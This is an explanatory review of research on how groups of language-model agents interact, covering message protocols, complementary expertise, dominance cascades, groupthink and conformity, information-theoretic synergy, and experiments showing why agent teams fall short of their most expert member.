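# Emergent Social Dynamics in Groups of Language-Model Agents: Complementary Expertise, Dominance Cascades and Groupthink

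## What is a group of language-model agents, and what do the three named dynamics mean?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is such a model running with its own instructions, its own record of what has happened so far (its context) and sometimes tools such as a web browser, so that it can act or speak in turn. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its surroundings and acts in pursuit of goals. The paper distinguishes the agent from its underlying model because behaviour depends on context as well as on the model. Two agents running on the same model can behave quite differently if only one has read a particular document.

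A group of language-model agents is a set of agents that exchange text. A controlling program takes what one agent wrote and pastes it into the text that another agent reads before its next turn. Developers build such groups hoping the agents will catch one another's mistakes or pool what they know. Sometimes they do, but sometimes they follow one speaker or agree too soon, and settle on a wrong answer that one of them could have corrected.

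### How a group exchanges messages

A group's protocol is the set of rules for how its agents exchange messages. In a sequential protocol, each agent sees what earlier speakers said before it answers. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes a committee of five agents that spent 20 rounds choosing among three designs for universal health coverage under a spending cap. After each turn, the program added the agent's message, preferences and confidence to the transcript, and the next agent read the whole transcript.

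In a simultaneous protocol, all agents answer at once and see one another's answers only in the next round. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of one small model this way for three rounds. From the second round on, each agent in their standard set-up received its nine peers' previous answers and a shortened version of their reasoning.

The choice between these protocols determines how many independent opinions a group starts with. Ten agents that answer at the same time give the group ten independent opinions, while in a sequential discussion only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else's response. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that a strong agent has more influence when it speaks first than when it speaks last. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by asking every agent privately before the discussion. Pappu, El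 and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four, which then talked for four rounds in random speaking order.

Agents also need not see every other agent's answers. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), the agents form a ring, and each reads only its own last answer and the previous agent's. In a ring of five, an idea that starts with one agent takes four rounds to reach the last. The number of rounds therefore matters more when each agent sees fewer of the others' answers.

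Finally, the group needs a way to turn several opinions into one answer. Pappu and colleagues took a majority vote after the discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna used a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins even if fewer than half the agents hold it. A designer can also appoint a judge. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one "representative" agent received the answers and reasons of five peers and decided alone.

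A group can also pick one member at random and use its answer. The chance of a correct result then equals the members' average accuracy, whereas a vote can raise or lower that chance. If two of three agents have the right answer, a vote always picks it and a random draw picks it two times in three. If only one agent has it and the other two agree on a wrong answer, the vote always fails and a random draw still succeeds one time in three. The outcome of a final vote therefore combines the effect of the discussion with the effect of the voting rule.

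### One discussion, played three ways

Suppose a museum has to move a painting by road on one day between Monday and Thursday, and asks three agents for the cheapest day on which the move can go ahead. All three know that the van costs 500 euros on Monday, 400 on Tuesday, 600 on Wednesday and 700 on Thursday. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Agent | What only this agent knows | Its answer if asked alone |
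|---|---|---|
| A | A storm will stop road transport on Monday | Tuesday |
| B | A bridge on the only route closes on Tuesday | Monday |
| C | There is no loading crew on Wednesday | Tuesday |

Thursday is the only day that works, and no agent would choose it alone. A vote without any discussion would give Tuesday.

In this version of the story, the agents talk for two rounds under a sequential protocol. A proposes Tuesday and mentions that the storm rules out Monday. B replies that the bridge closes on Tuesday and, with Monday also ruled out, proposes Wednesday. C points out that Wednesday has no crew, which leaves Thursday. In the second round, A and B check Thursday against what they know, find no obstacle and agree. This is an example of complementary expertise, in which members know or can do different things, so the group could in principle outdo each of them. It may not do so in practice.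 The agents hold the same three facts in every version of the story, but the discussion brings out all three only in this one.

In another run B speaks first. It writes three confident paragraphs in favour of Monday and does not mention the bridge. A has the storm warning in its context, but it replies that B's plan looks thorough and answers Monday. C would have chosen Tuesday on price, but it treats the two endorsements as separate checks and also answers Monday. In the second round B cites the others' agreement as support, and A now has two peers against it instead of one. None of the agents mentions the storm. This is a dominance cascade, in which one agent's early influence leads others to defer, and their deference leads still others to defer. Only one of the three agents favoured Monday before the discussion, so an initial majority cannot explain the result. The group might well have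 reached a different answer if A had spoken first and given its own view.

Groupthink is premature agreement in which doubts and contrary information are not voiced or not weighed. In this version of the example, the three agents answer simultaneously, so nobody speaks first. A and C answer Tuesday. B answers Monday and adds that there may be a problem with the bridge on Tuesday. When the three see one another's answers, B switches to Tuesday and drops the remark. A and C note with approval that everyone now agrees, but neither asks about the bridge, so the doubt B voiced is never weighed.

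All three runs ended in a unanimous vote, so telling them apart requires looking at why the agents changed their answers. A revision is any change in an agent's answer between two points of a discussion, for better or worse. Conformity is a revision towards peers' answers that is caused by the peers holding those answers, and not by new evidence or argument. In the first run, B had good grounds for moving to Thursday, since C had supplied a fact. In the last run, B conformed, moving to Tuesday because its peers had chosen it.

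*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group can outperform single agents when its more competent members have more influence. Competence isn't directly visible in a message, so the paper studies signs that might stand in for it, such as an agent's confidence (which B showed in its three paragraphs about Monday), how confident the others perceive it to be, and how much it agreed with them at the start.

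### Where the terms come from

Psychologists and economists developed most of this vocabulary to describe people. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked each student to match lines by length in a group whose other members, on his instructions, unanimously chose a wrong line in 12 of 18 trials. The 123 students went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their selections, although people judging alone err less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the wrong answer.

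Groupthink is a newer idea, which The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, traces to work that Irving Janis published from 1971 onwards. In *Groupthink*, Janis examined fiascos such as the failed American landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba. He blamed them on groups wanting agreement so much that they failed to appraise the alternatives realistically. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, had objected to the landing in a memorandum but then kept quiet in the meetings.

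Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate was picked by 83% of groups when every member had read all the facts, but by 18% when each member had seen only some of that candidate's merits. Their explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up in discussion if several people know it, or if it supports what they already prefer. The museum's problem has the same structure, called a hidden profile. The facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, and the facts held by single members reveal the right one once pooled. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, have since built such tasks for model agents.

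The idea of a cascade comes from economics, where two models explain how people with no preference for conformity can still end up copying each other. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B, with prior odds very slightly favouring A. Ninety-nine of them have a private hint that B is better, but the one whose hint favours A chooses first. The second person's hint cancels out the first person's, so she follows the prior odds and picks A, as does everyone after her. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) give the general definition that a cascade occurs when a person's action no longer depends on their private information.

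"Dominance cascade" is a descriptive label, not an established term in any of these fields, and it joins two older ideas, the dominant speaker effect and the information cascade. The dominant speaker effect is the tendency of people who talk more often or at greater length to have outsized influence, which Ko and colleagues apply to agents by varying the length of an argument. It accounts for the early lead, and the information cascade accounts for how that lead spreads. Bikhchandani and colleagues come close to combining the two in their "fashion leader", a slightly better informed person who decides first and whom everyone else then copies. A dominant speaker among agents, though, need not be better informed. Similarly, Asch's interviews showed that many of the students who yielded to the majority suspected its members were "sheep" following the first responder, but went along anyway.

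Researchers use looser definitions when they study models. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a cascade is present when the earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the case does. This criterion is easier to measure than the economists' but weaker, because it could be met even if the early agents read the evidence well and the later ones checked it and agreed, with no one ignoring anything.

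### What the human words do and do not claim

When applied to agents, all these terms describe behaviour and do not imply human motives such as fear of exclusion. People themselves conform for different reasons. Some of Asch's students concluded that they were wrong and the group was right, some did not want to spoil his results, and others were anxious to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. Janis distinguished groupthink, in which members have absorbed the group's norms, from silence out of fear of punishment. According to a McGraw Hill textbook page, Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt objected that half of his symptoms of groupthink have nothing to do with seeking agreement.

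Little of this psychology transfers to ten copies of a model that exchange three rounds of text and have no shared history. Bertalanič and Fortuna write of "peer-induced groupthink", but they measure how often agents adopt the most common answer among their peers, which is more plainly called conformity. They attribute it to training on human feedback, which they say teaches models to agree with whoever they are talking to. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't test it, because it compares protocols and does not vary the training. Another possible explanation comes from the economists' models. Agreement between two peers is some evidence that they are right, so an agent that gives it weight is not necessarily making a mistake.

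"Emergent" here means only that a pattern appears in the group that tests of single agents do not reveal. If agent A reads its storm warning correctly, it will never propose Monday for the painting when asked alone, yet the group that included A did. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction among models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn what the individuals preferred. The researchers' university, City St George's, compares this to a traffic jam, which nobody can understand by studying one car.

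An emergent pattern can be as explicable as a traffic jam. The protocol and the way each agent responds to what it reads may explain it completely. Part of the pattern can even be observed in a single agent if the tester gives it scripted peers, as Asch did with people. Such a test shows how readily an agent yields, but it doesn't account for the possibility that peers in a real group are yielding too.

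### Strong and weak synergy

Pappu and colleagues judge a group's performance by two standards from research on human teams. Strong synergy means the group equals or exceeds its best member. Weak synergy means it exceeds the members' average but not the best member. Suppose three agents working alone answer 60%, 70% and 80% of a set of questions correctly. A group score of 75% is weak synergy, 80% or more is strong, and 70% or less is neither. In the studies Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams can achieve strong synergy when it is clear who the expert is and members can demonstrate that a solution is right. When teams don't know who the expert is, they usually achieve only weak synergy.

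To compare tasks with different scales, Pappu and colleagues compute a relative synergy gap:

(best member's score − group's score) ÷ best member's score

For the group at 75%, this gives 5 ÷ 80, or about 6%. A gap of zero counts as strong synergy, so a group can achieve strong synergy by finding its best member and doing what that member says, without combining its members' expertise.

Pappu and colleagues therefore use a more demanding benchmark on question-and-answer tests, the share of questions that at least one member got right. It includes questions that weaker members got right and the strongest got wrong. It still measures only how well a group could do by choosing among its members' existing answers. In the museum example, the benchmark would be zero because no member started with the answer, Thursday, but the group found it after two rounds of discussion.

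## When do agents with different skills complement each other?

Agents are most likely to add to one another's work when a task splits into independent parts. Searching software for security flaws is such a task, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't hinder another agent's search of a different file. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which the company had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects. The agents had the same prompt but separate virtual machines. They could coordinate on a shared forum, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were new and valid.

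The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while independent agents on the same model, each pointed at one section of the code, found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model works with) and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many flaws per token. Anthropic had also told the independent agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside them. Counting only flaws in the core code, the group found perhaps one and a half times as many per token, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

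The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with only 12 in common, and Anthropic concludes that the methods largely complement each other. But the independent agents added only nine flaws that the group had missed. The overlap also compares two ways of searching, so it doesn't show whether the agents within the group complemented one another. Better evidence for that is that they built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although they had all started from the same prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many flaws this specialisation produced. Finding out would require another group of 45 agents, free to search anywhere but without a forum. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinated group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

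### Coordination against extra computation

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) ran controls of this kind on other tasks. They trained a model to work as an organisation, in which one "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists who share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same model, so the specialists differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read. The training rewarded the organisation as a whole, without estimating each agent's contribution.

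The researchers then compared the organisation with three alternatives. The first was a single agent working normally. The second was a single agent that had to keep going until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. The third used eight agents that never communicated, and the same model then read their work and picked one answer. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents |
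|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematics) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (software) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Hard (software) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

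Most of the organisation's advantage over one agent comes from the extra computation. On the benchmarks where the organisation did better, a single agent with the same number of tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate agents came within a point of the organisation on average, but did well on different tasks. The organisation was well ahead on professional work and research, which require dividing up material and putting it back together. The separate agents did best on search, where one of eight attempts often succeeds and the model can recognise the right answer.

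The clearer benefit of coordination was speed. The researchers estimate that the organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time the long-thinking single agent needed, and in under 60% of the time the separate agents needed. Even this benefit may depend on training. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same organisation without the training, each scored lower than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The researchers note that the models may have struggled with the unfamiliar software rather than with coordination.

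### When one agent's work depends on another's

The organisation gained nothing on the coding benchmarks, and Anthropic's second large trial suggests why. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. The parts of a game have to fit together, so a change by one agent can break what another has written. Anthropic tried three prompts, which told the agents to form teams, specified the teams, or put a single agent in charge as CEO. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were confusing.

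The groups did differ in how they worked, which Anthropic measured in two ways. The first was the fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the project. The second was code sharing, the fraction of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much the agent wrote in each file. For example, suppose an agent writes 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another. Others wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score near zero means that the agent works almost entirely on its own files.

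Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and merged very few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but the typical agent worked almost only on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of code sharing. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents collaborate well or that they work separately.

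It is often sensible for agents to work separately, but this fails when two tasks need the same code. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of such programming tasks in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In 70 pairs, which they call complementary, the two pieces of code have to work together. A mismatch might occur if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In the other 85, which they call contradictory, both tasks change the same code in incompatible ways, although there is a solution that satisfies both.

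When one agent running on Opus 4.8 received both tasks, it solved 86% of the complementary pairs and 62% of the contradictory ones. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, solved 57% and 16%. Each usually completed its own task, but failures appeared when their code was combined. Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a little of the loss. Their messages were mostly about the right things, but some agents read them too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Since Opus 4.8 had merged most of its changes in Anthropic's game, its success there probably depended a lot on agents staying out of each other's work. An earlier benchmark, *CooperBench* (2026), also found that pairs of coding agents had success rates 30% lower on average than one agent doing both jobs,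 across more than 600 tasks.

Over training, the agents in Zarov and colleagues' organisations came to depend on each other less. Early on, 71% of their plans for building software from scratch split the program into components for different agents to write. By the end, 36% did. The share of plans in which one agent owns the code while others test and review it rose from 22% to 49%. This is a plausible way for agents to complement each other in programming, because writing and checking are different jobs that call for less joint editing, but it still didn't produce a gain on the coding benchmarks.

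### Where the differences come from

Copies of one model tend to act alike. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. Mixing models is an obvious remedy. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different models into a group chat, mostly to plan a food delivery app on a budget of 50,000 euros. The prompt gave each agent its own name and the others' names, and assigned no roles. The agents wrote 13,786 messages in 208 runs covering 12 versions of the experiment.

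Two other models checked every message for five habits: very short replies without content, comments on the conversation itself, giving a task to a named colleague, naming specific technologies, and agreeing with a named colleague. An agent's profile records how often it shows each habit. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which here equals 1 when two agents show the habits in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. The average similarity was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

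Mixing models did not always keep the agents different. When they saw one another's real model names instead of labels such as "Agent-A", similarity rose to 0.77. With an empty prompt, it rose to 0.89, higher than among the copies. But similarity was only 0.56 when just the list of other agents was removed, so it isn't clear which part of the short prompt had kept it lower.

El Kandoussi argues that the habits come from interaction, because 64.3% of messages in the mixed groups showed at least one of them, against 4.2% when agents worked alone. Part of that difference is true by definition, since an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or give tasks to. The drop in messages that name specific technologies, from 39% to 4%, is better evidence. The groups also included an eighth model, which sent only error notices because its provider had withdrawn it. The others reacted to its absence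 13 times, in 6 of the 21 standard runs. Usually they only remarked on it, but in five cases an agent took over its work or reassigned it.

The study measured behaviour, not the quality of the plans. An agent that hands out tasks and one that recommends databases may still make the same mistakes, and a group benefits most from members who make different ones. Suppose two agents each answer 80% of questions correctly. If they fail on the same questions, at least one of them is right 80% of the time. That rises to 96% if their errors are independent and to 100% if they never fail together. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) applies this idea to choosing teams by scoring candidate models on their quality, how little their errors coincide and how much their predictions differ. These teams consistently beat teams chosen for quality alone. To benefit, a group must still follow whichever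 member is right, and groups often fail to do so even when they know who the expert is.

Mixing models can also make coordination harder. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares six mixed teams, each with a warrior, a forager and a miner, with teams that use three copies of one of the same models. Every mixed team earned less of the coordination reward, but most earned more on the basic tasks. Five of the six had overall scores within 0.8 percentage points of the single-model teams' average.

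Developers can also create differences by assigning roles. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) tested the effect of removing role descriptions from the prompts of groups solving mathematics problems. All the agents in a group proposed their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, compared with at least 84.6% without them. The roles divided the work, mainly because planner agents seldom gave an answer, but they did not improve the groups' first answers.

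### A test for more than a collection

Agents can score well as a group without needing each other. One simple check is to run each member alone, as *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) does with agents trained to play Overcooked, a game about preparing and delivering meals. In one kitchen, a trained pair scored well, but both agents also delivered meals when they played alone, so neither depended on the other. In another kitchen that requires cooperation, a trained pair averaged 7.57 deliveries, but neither agent could make any alone.

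*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops a statistical test that works on the record of what a group did. The test uses the information-theory definition of synergy, which is information that several sources provide together and none provides alone. Strong and weak synergy instead compare a group's score with its members' scores.

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) works through the standard example, a circuit called XOR. The circuit outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. All four input combinations are equally likely.

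| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so learning it provides 1 bit of information. Knowing only the first input leaves both outputs equally likely, so that input alone provides 0 bits about the output. The same is true of the second input. Together, the two inputs determine the output, so they provide 1 bit. The synergy is the information they provide together minus the information they provide separately, which is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit.

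The same subtraction gives different results for other kinds of information. If both inputs are copies of a one-bit output, it gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, because the information is redundant. If the output has two bits and each input supplies a different one, it gives 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. So two agents who each know a different half of an answer would complement each other perfectly but show no synergy in this sense. Redundancy can also hide synergy, as in a circuit Griffith and Koch describe that has one bit of each, for which the subtraction gives zero. A positive result is therefore more informative than a zero or negative one.

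### The number-guessing game

Riedl applied the idea to a game in which group members have to differ to win. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 187, and every agent halves the remaining range each time. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high, and then 12, for a total of 120, which is too low. After trying 18, 21 and 19, they get stuck, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten: 18 gives 180 and 19 gives 190. They could reach 187 if seven of them guessed 19 and three guessed 18, but they have to arrive at this split without talking.

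To test for synergy, Riedl needed a quantity that describes the whole group, which he calls the macro signal. He used the group's error, meaning the total of the guesses minus the target. His main criterion is a subtraction like the one for XOR:

(bits that the group's error gives about its error in the next round) − (sum of the bits that each agent's guess gives about the group's error in the next round)

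A positive result means that the state of the whole group predicts the group's future better than its members' separate contributions do. These estimates tend to be too high when the record is short, so Riedl also computed them on shuffled records, which should contain no real coordination.

One way of shuffling swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the group's total the same but destroys any stable roles, such as one agent always guessing low. If the real record has more synergy than these shuffled versions, it matters who guessed what. The other way cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them. Each guess still belongs to the agent that made it, but the longer sequences in which agents adjust to one another are lost. More synergy in the real record than in these versions means that it matters how the agents adapted over time.

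Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the last condition, the agents had personas and were told to think about what others might guess.

Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In all three, the median score on the main criterion was above zero after correction for the shuffled records, and Riedl concludes that such groups can be more than collections of individuals. This conclusion depends on tests that pool many groups, because only about 3.5% of the groups gave a significant result at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce.

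On a second measure, of how well two agents' guesses together predict their next ones, 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups showed significant synergy, but only 18% of persona groups that were also told to think about others did. Members of these last groups differed from one another most consistently, however, and only in these groups did the guesses of three agents taken together reliably predict the group's next error. Riedl interprets this as complementary roles directed at a shared goal, though the prompt had asked for something very similar by telling each agent to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

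Riedl repeated the game with four other models, running 100 groups in each condition. The percentages of groups that found the number were as follows.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Groups with personas succeeded more often for every model, but the extra instruction raised success further only for Llama 3.1 70B. Some Qwen3 agents kept trying to reconcile the halving strategy with what others might be doing and never settled on a guess, until Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess. Differences between agents aren't enough for a group to succeed. With the smallest model, agents differed measurably from each other in 86% of plain groups, yet most groups swung between too high and too low and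 never found the number. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

A single agent that guessed the total directly could find any whole number from 0 to 500 in at most nine attempts by halving the range, and Riedl does not claim that a group does better. The game shows how agents coordinate when they must work as a group.

The link between synergy and success is also tentative. In the first ten rounds of the GPT-4.1 games, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the two together did. Riedl attributes this to a group's need for members who contribute different things while working toward the same goal. Riedl and Rosas (2026) build on this in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, proposing that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about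 the task's outcome. Perfectly synchronised copies can't meet this condition because they all provide the same information, but copies of one model can if their instructions or experiences differ. Riedl and Rosas add that synergy is fragile. One input to XOR gives no information about the output without the other input, whereas redundant information survives the loss of a member.

The amount of synergy a researcher finds depends on the method. For the AND circuit, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the subtraction gives 0.19 bits and another measure that Griffith and Koch review gives 0.5. A third method, which Riedl and Rosas work through, gives 0.31. They recommend that researchers state which measure they used and check the result with a second one. They also warn that finding synergy in a record doesn't establish what caused it. To identify the cause, an experimenter has to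 change something at random, as Riedl did with the prompts.

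## Why do teams fall short of their most expert member?

A team can do worse than its best member because it doesn't know who that member is, or because it knows but doesn't follow that member's advice. Pappu and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two failures. They conclude that teams mainly fail to use expertise, even when every member has been told who the expert is. Their evidence is good on ranking tasks, which they ran with small models, but more mixed on question-and-answer tests, where teams scored about as well as their best member.

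### Ranking equipment on the Moon

In two of the ranking tasks, NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. NASA and the US Coast Guard supplied the correct rankings. The team's error is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions, so an item ranked third that belongs first adds two. In the third task, Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates in a hidden profile.

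The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or an even mix of the two. To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent information the others lacked. In the survival tasks, the expert received the official reasoning about each item's usefulness but not the ranking itself, so experts still made mistakes. After the four rounds of discussion, each agent gave a final answer, and the majority decided the team's answer.

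Some teams never learned that they had an expert. In others, before the discussion, all members read a message that named the agent with "the most accurate individual ranking". The message instructed them to adopt that agent's whole ranking as a baseline, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging. The table shows the average errors (lower is better).

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
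|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.03 | 25.08 | 25.35 | 16.22 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.38 | 31.83 | 30.59 | 19.11 |
| Student Body President | 2.60 | 6.13 | 4.57 | 1.78 |

A random ranking of 15 items would have an error of about 75, so even the worst of these teams did much better than chance. On the Moon task, an expert working alone misplaced items by one place on average, and a team that knew who its expert was misplaced them by 1.7 places.

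Pappu and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is the improvement that comes from naming the expert. The leveraging gap is the remaining difference in performance between the team with a named expert and the expert alone. On the Moon task, naming the expert didn't help, so the whole shortfall is a leveraging gap. Naming the expert removed about a tenth of the shortfall on Lost at Sea and nearly half on Student Body President, so on that last task the teams also had trouble recognising their expert.

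The relative synergy gap for errors is (team's error − expert's error) ÷ expert's error. When teams were told which member was the expert, the gap averaged between 58.6% and 81.8% on the three tasks. Human teams can match an expert they know about, but the researchers did not test people under the same protocol. The voting rule may also contribute to the difference. An expert that never changes its ranking still has only one vote in four, so the team can match it only if other members adopt that ranking.

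The runs in the last column of the table test whether discussion itself distorts what an expert knows. When all four members had the expert information, the team did about as well as one expert alone, so exchanging messages did no obvious harm. But there were only nine such runs per task, and four agents with the same information have little to disagree about, so the control doesn't show how well a team handles disagreement when no member is an expert.

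In another version, the researchers divided the expert information among all four members. On Student Body President, telling the team who knew what reduced its error from 5.03 to 3.80. A single agent with all the information had an error of 2.60. That difference is small given the variation between runs, and the comparison is harder on the team because no member had all the information. On the Moon task, telling the team who knew what barely helped, and its error was still 29.43.

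A more forceful message did help. The researchers improved the message for the Moon task with GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that work best. GEPA produced a long set of rules in which copying the expert's answer exactly is described as "the safest strategy". The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the expert working alone (13.6). So agents can largely follow an expert if the instructions leave them little choice. But a designer who knows which agent is best could get a better result by using that agent's answer without a discussion.

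### Compromise as an explanation

The conversations suggest that the milder message failed because other agents sought a compromise with the expert. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the light side of the Moon and their spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent replied that both sides had valid points and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

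Pappu and colleagues contrast this with an idea from the philosophy of authority that a recognised expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own, not just be weighed against it. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro label four kinds of behaviour in about 30 conversations per task, all from teams that knew who their expert was. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. The table shows how the frequency of each behaviour correlates with the team's shortfall. A positive number means teams that showed more of the behaviour tended to do worse.

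| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert accommodates the others | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Teams did worse when non-experts proposed compromises and when experts accepted them, but only on two of the three tasks. None of the correlations for Lost at Sea is statistically significant, nor is the Moon task's correlation for experts holding their position.

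The link between deference and good results is also partly built into the measure, because a team that copies its expert has no shortfall by definition. The correlation for compromise is more informative, but it doesn't show that compromise causes the shortfall. Teams that disagree more at the start may both propose more compromises and end up further from the expert. An experiment could settle this by scripting the expert to hold firm in some teams and give way in others.

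A standard model of opinion change, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, shows how an accommodating expert could harm a team. In a simple version, each agent's opinion after a round is

s × (the group's current average) + (1 − s) × (the agent's initial opinion)

where s is the agent's susceptibility to the others, from 0 to 1. Suppose the heating unit belongs in 13th place. The expert puts it there, and the three other agents put it fifth. If all four have a susceptibility of 0.8, the expert drifts to about eighth place and the group's average stays at seventh, where it began. If the expert's susceptibility is zero, it never moves. The others then shift to ninth place, and the average rises to tenth.

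The value of 0.8 is realistic for some older models. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), average susceptibility was over 80% in groups of identical agents after 20 rounds of discussion. The models included GPT-4o mini, which Pappu and colleagues also used. But assuming a fixed tendency to average is probably too simple. When Bause and colleagues applied the Friedkin–Johnsen model to groups of agents, they found that stubbornness and influence change with the question.

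### Larger teams and saboteurs

If agents averaged their opinions, an expert would matter less in a larger team. In the heating unit example, a team of two would rank the unit ninth, a team of four seventh and a team of eight sixth. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of these three sizes, each with one expert, and found that larger teams fell further short of the expert on all three ranking tasks. The correlations between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 and were significant whether or not the team knew who the expert was.

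This is weaker evidence for averaging than it may seem, because each larger team also had a smaller proportion of experts, so an ordinary vote would produce the same trend. The researchers suggest that larger teams may also struggle with longer conversations, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from pressure to compromise. The experiment also doesn't show that adding members is harmful in general, because the researchers never added a second expert.

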